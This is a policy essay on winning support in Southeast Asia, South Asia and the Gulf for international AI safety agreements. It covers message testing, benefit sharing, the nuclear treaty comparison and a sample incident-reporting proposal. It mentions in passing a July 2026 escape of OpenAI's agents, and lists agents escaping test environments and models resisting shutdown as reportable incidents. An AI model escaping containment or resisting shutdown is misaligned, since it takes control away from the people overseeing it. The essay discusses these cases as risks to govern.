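People may support a rule without doing anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It surveyed 1,063 people, all in the United States, on 20 and 21 October 2025.

The test used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. People saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to rank messages they might otherwise all rate highly.

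Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The scores are relative, so existential risk could come last and still move some people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health score, and a better-written warning about loss of control might have scored higher than the three messages on existential risk that Trippenbach and colleagues tried.

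They suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The message test did not examine these explanations separately. The third fits the results best, because losing a job or a child coming to harm is easy to imagine. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they scored better than messages about inequality.

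None of the respondents lived in Southeast Asia, South Asia or the Gulf, so the ranking is only a hypothesis about these regions. A separate survey by the same group covered the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, but no country in Asia. The jobs theme might rank high in the Philippines and India, where job fears are highest, and lower in Thailand.

The list of themes would also need to change. The six did not include scams or dependence on AI, two common worries in Southeast Asia, and messages about these could be the two strongest there.

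Political action would also be a poor measure of a message's success in some of these countries. An American can write to a member of Congress at no risk, but a foreign worker in Dubai has no representative and could be deported for organising a protest. Researchers there might do better to ask whether a message makes people discuss AI with their families or use it more carefully.

Even where people can act, fear for their jobs may not lead them to demand safety measures. In American focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Southeast Asian governments already offer training as their main answer to automation. A worker in Manila who believes a warning about job losses may therefore take a course in using AI without asking who is testing the models.

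## How support for international safety measures might be built

Fear of AI does not automatically lead people to support an international agreement, and in much of these regions the public could not make a government join one. People who want such agreements disagree about how to win support. Some would argue openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and others would start with harms people already feel. A third group would offer technology in exchange for restraint, and a fourth would work mainly through officials. Sceptics doubt that countries without leading AI companies should sign at all.

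### Arguing openly from catastrophic risk

Abungu and colleagues make the fullest case for warning poorer countries directly about the worst dangers. In their 2024 paper, they assume that AI able to outperform people at much valuable work could arrive within five to ten years, and that no country can protect itself through domestic rules alone. If a government blocks a dangerous model, people can still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides their location. The computers that run the model may also be abroad, where the government can't control them.

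They therefore want governments to act while developers are still building the technology. They recommend expert groups that specifically study highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments. They also argue that it would be especially unjust if a technology built mainly to benefit rich countries killed people in poor ones.

The case does not depend on extinction, because five of the paper's six dangers are of other kinds, such as poverty, war and repression. This helps answer the objection that officials and voters have more immediate problems. Warnings about extinction did worst in the American message test, but an argument meant for a few dozen officials does not have to work as a slogan. Campaigners can also now point to a real event, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

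Abungu and colleagues' argument fits some countries better than others. They exclude Singapore from their "Global South", and their points about cheap labour and weak institutions barely apply to the United Arab Emirates. Their warning that AI could entrench authoritarian rule may also put off some of the governments they need to persuade.

Openness about catastrophic risk has a clear advantage, because a government that joined an agreement for that reason would expect limits on training. A government that joined to fight scams might leave when its partners proposed them. Researchers could test this by warning officials in several countries about either catastrophe or scams, then asking whether they would accept a costly limit on developers. Asking again six months later would show which kind of support lasts.

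### Starting from harms people already feel

The second strategy starts by addressing scams, lost jobs and dangers to children, then moves to stricter rules once people trust the regulators. Carnegie Endowment (2024) supports the first step, reporting that experts see an urgent need to include the Global South's own priorities in AI governance. The American message test, in which warnings about jobs and children did best, also supports it. Nobody prominent seems to have set out the later steps in detail.

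Those later steps are the weak point, because rules against scams do not restrain the companies that build the most advanced systems. A law that made banks refund victims of voice-cloning scams would change how banks check payments, but a developer could still train and release a system that nobody can control. The government might even consider AI dealt with and move on to other issues.

Campaigners can reduce this problem by choosing rules that serve both purposes. An office that collects reports of AI-assisted fraud could also collect reports of AI agents that break out of their test environments. Requiring child-safety tests for chatbots would give regulators practice in examining models before release.

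Requiring data centres to disclose their energy and water use could appeal both to villagers worried about their wells and to inspectors looking for secret AI training runs. *Southeast Asia's AI Advancement Demands Greater Openness and Accountability* (Thailand Business News, 2026) urges governments to adopt such a rule. It reports a survey in which 47.9% of Southeast Asians were positive about AI's environmental impact, 30.2% were negative and 21.9% were uncertain. The rule could also help to enforce limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring of power consumption among the ways to find undeclared AI chips, although electricity figures alone cannot show what the chips are doing.

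It is not yet clear whether governments that act on a familiar harm go on to act on advanced AI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over sexualised deepfakes in January 2026. By early November, neither had signed that autumn's Call for Control or Paris Call, though ten months is too short to judge.

### Offering access in return for restraint

Countries that lead in AI could share its benefits with countries that accept safety rules in return. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things to share: the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and training), access to finished systems, and money from AI profits. They reason that without such sharing, some countries will ignore or refuse common standards for fear of holding back their own industries.

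Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), names four things that matter for access to AI: price, whether foreign governments allow access, performance in local languages, and how hard it is to change supplier. A hospital in Phnom Penh would gain little from a free model that makes mistakes in Khmer. Computing power is also scarce. *From Divide to Delivery*, by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that India would need to nearly double its data-centre capacity by 2026 just to meet domestic demand.

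Dennis and colleagues raise objections to their own idea. The market may spread AI without any bargain. When they wrote, sending a leading model a million tokens (fragments of words) and getting a million back cost about $18, or 9% of India's monthly economic output per person, but prices were falling fast. Rich countries may break their promises. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Sharing could give more people access to dangerous systems, and whoever controlled a system could threaten foreign countries that came to depend on it.

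Rivalry between suppliers creates another difficulty. *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as caught between the American-led Pax Silica initiative and the Chinese-led WAICO. If one power offered chips only to countries that accepted safety tests and the other offered them without conditions, a government could take the second offer. The bargain would work best if Washington and Beijing set the same conditions.

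Some of these problems have partial solutions. Providers of shared computing power can check what kind of work customers run on it, and let people use a model without handing over the model itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a system in which inspectors would look more closely at a data centre if its computing patterns did not match its declared work. A country could lose its access to the shared computing pool for serious or repeated violations. The agreement could protect recipients by requiring suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing anything.

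The best evidence for this strategy would be a case in which a government accepted a burdensome safety rule in exchange for technology. The American chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come closest, but their best-known conditions concern China rather than AI safety.

### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual model for offering countries access to a technology in return for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted inspections. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* protects every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It gave the original non-nuclear members 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement, and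 18 months from the start of talks to bring it into force.

AI is harder to divide into peaceful and dangerous uses than nuclear technology. Power stations normally run on uranium enriched far below the level a bomb needs, and inspectors can measure uranium. The same AI model may help to design a vaccine or a pathogen, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more at almost no cost. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce and inspectors can count them.

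Countries' reasons for joining an AI agreement also differ from their reasons for joining a nuclear one. A state that gave up nuclear weapons gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same. Thailand would gain little from a promise by Laos not to train a leading AI model, because Laos has no means of training one.

The nuclear bargain is also a poor example to cite in South Asia. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory, Pakistan stayed out too, and both built nuclear weapons. Members are still arguing over its terms. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the latest review deadlocked over Iran, after regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, peaceful nuclear uses and the spread of weapons. Governments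 that want to copy the treaty should therefore specify what the leading countries will provide, such as how much computing power they will supply each year.

### Working through officials and regional bodies

Campaigners could also concentrate on ministries, regulators and ASEAN, as Chua and colleagues largely do in their recommendations. A few well-informed officials may achieve more than a large public campaign, because many people in these regions trust their governments to regulate AI and have few ways to press them on it.

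But those officials have other priorities and face few consequences for neglecting safety if the public is not watching. ASEAN also moves slowly. It released a roadmap on responsible AI in March 2025 but, according to Chua and colleagues, had not endorsed it or carried it out by the middle of that year.

Safety requirements could be added to projects that officials already want. Baharudin reports that Singapore's plans as the next ASEAN chair include shared AI tools for the region's companies. ASEAN could include a tool only if its supplier had tested it in the region's main languages and agreed to report serious failures. Officials might accept this more readily than a separate safety law, because companies are more likely to adopt tools they trust.

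History suggests that officials from these regions can change rules that richer countries wrote. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, give two examples:

- **Medicines:** In 2001 African governments, joined by India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand among others, asked for trade rules on patents that would not obstruct public health. Members of the World Trade Organization then confirmed that governments could license copies of patented medicines without the owner's consent. AIDS activists had also campaigned for this, so officials did not achieve it alone.
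- **Climate change:** At the Paris talks in 2015, India insisted that rich countries should do more because they had caused more of the problem. The agreement says that developed countries should take the lead with cuts across their whole economies, and encourages developing countries to move towards similar targets.

In both cases, developing countries won more freedom for themselves rather than stricter rules for everyone. Abungu, Malonza and Adan warn that the same could happen with AI. If their governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they may use their influence to weaken safety rules. The three researchers recommend including these governments in talks early, because countries that have to fight to be included will probably distrust the result.

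Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. The case for working through officials will be much stronger if, by the end of that year, ASEAN's AI safety network has its own staff and budget and members are sharing reports of real incidents.

### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Sceptics argue that international rules could make the advantage of today's AI leaders permanent. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, favours flexible national policies suited to each country's needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of advanced states could deepen divisions between countries, a criticism also made of the nuclear treaty.

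Some proposals give these critics good reason to worry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership that would train advanced models and supply them to licensed organisations in participating states. The paper discusses access for the Global South in a footnote.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is a harder case, because it would limit the leaders in AI too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any site with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council,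 and other countries could face sanctions if they stayed out of the agreement.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ or so calculations, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but an Indian company could not train a new one on that scale. The limit would apply equally to everyone from then on, but American and Chinese companies would still have systems that nobody else could lawfully match.

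The leaders would also give something up. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice the American lead and some useful technology. Without any limit, the leaders could pull further ahead, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that a single run could require $1 billion of computing power by 2027. An Indian start-up that could never spend so much would lose little from a ban on runs of that size, at least at first, but much more from a limit low enough to affect its own work.

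The details of testing rules matter for the same reason. If outside tests cost $2 million per model, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $5 million one, so a flat fee would favour the leaders. Applying the rules only to the most capable models, or raising fees with a developer's size, would protect newcomers.

Export controls can harm countries they are not aimed at. CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that American controls aimed at China could stop developing countries from building their own systems and push them towards Chinese technology. A safety agreement that relied on the same controls would need to guarantee supplies to members that followed the rules.

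Sceptics also say that countries without leading developers would gain nothing by signing. If the United States and China limited dangerous AI, Oman would be safer whether it signed or not. A simple calculation shows when signing would pay:

*d* × *L* + *b* > *c*

Here *L* is the loss the country would suffer in an AI catastrophe, *d* is how much its signature lowers the chance of one, *b* is the benefits only members receive, and *c* is the burden of following the rules. For Oman *d* is close to zero, so the agreement is worth signing only if *b* is larger than *c*. The sceptics are therefore right about agreements that offer small countries only safety.

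India and the Emirates are different because they could greatly weaken an agreement by staying out. To take invented figures, if a catastrophe would cost India $4 trillion and its signature lowered the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, signing would be worth $4 billion to India before counting any other benefit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. That reasoning is most convincing for countries whose choices affect the outcome.

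The countries leading AI development also have a reason to want small countries in an international safety agreement. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, argues that including the Global South would stop companies from exploiting gaps between national rules. A country whose rules could leave such a gap can ask for something in return for adopting the shared ones.

Governments could judge much of the charge that an agreement locks in existing developers' lead by reading its text. They should check who can change the limits, whether existing models face the same tests as new ones, and what a newcomer would have to pay. If no new developer had entered the market several years later, the sceptics would have a stronger case, though the cost of computing could also explain the lack of entrants.

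### An example: incident reports and outside tests

Suppose a group of governments proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a shared office within three days and to have outside experts test each model before release. Serious incidents would include an agent that escapes its test environment, a model that resists shutdown, and a major fraud or cyberattack carried out with a model's help. The proposal does not limit the size of training runs, so it protects the leaders less than a fixed limit would.

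| | Indonesia | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Large market | Large market and aspiring developer | Investor and host of data centres |
| What it could contribute | Reports from users and tests in local languages | Engineers, testers and bargaining power | Incident reports from data centres |
| What it would probably want | Trained staff and useful warnings | A share in writing the rules, and computing power | Reliable chip supplies and quick, confidential tests |
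| Hardest problem | Few specialists | Foreign control over its models | Dependence on Washington |

**Indonesia** would need help to act on the information it receives, such as a warning that a new agent can break into hospital computers. The proposal could include funding for a small Indonesian team in direct contact with the shared office. Testers should also check for scams in Indonesian and Javanese, so that the public gets an early benefit it can recognise. A UN or ASEAN office would suit Indonesia better than an American or Chinese one, because its government would not have to choose between the two powers.

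India would probably object if foreigners wrote the tests and judged Indian models. An international agreement could give India an equal vote on the rules and recognise qualified Indian laboratories, so that a model tested in Bengaluru would not need another test in California. It could also offer Indian universities the computing power they need for safety research.

India might ask for lighter duties for developing countries, as it did on climate change. That principle would work badly for AI. Greenhouse gases add up, so the world can allow a poor country extra emissions and cut more elsewhere, but a single uncontrollable model could do great harm wherever its developer is based. A better rule would exempt less capable models in every country, which would spare most Indian start-ups while still covering the most capable models.

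**The United Arab Emirates** would want assurance that the rules would not leave expensive data centres idle. Testers could work to a fixed deadline, with extra time only if they found a serious danger, and protect commercial secrets. The Emirates may also have its own models to test, since Dennis and colleagues list it among the countries where companies are pursuing the most advanced AI.

The Emirates needs chips most, and the other members cannot promise them. The United States could offer faster export licences to data centres that report incidents, but American officials have rejected global governance of AI. Even without such an offer, the Emirates could write the reporting rule into its data-centre contracts.

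The proposal would also need a way to make foreign developers comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan under which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet the standards. If the United States stayed outside, these restrictions could cut Indonesians off from tools they use every day. India and Indonesia could start with a milder measure, making reports and tests a condition of selling AI to government agencies. This condition would be harder to evade than a ban, which people can get around with a virtual private network.

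Indonesia could join before India and the Emirates, because it has no leading developer for the rules to slow down and it would get the warnings. If its officials received nothing useful in the first year, India and the Emirates would have good reason to stay out.
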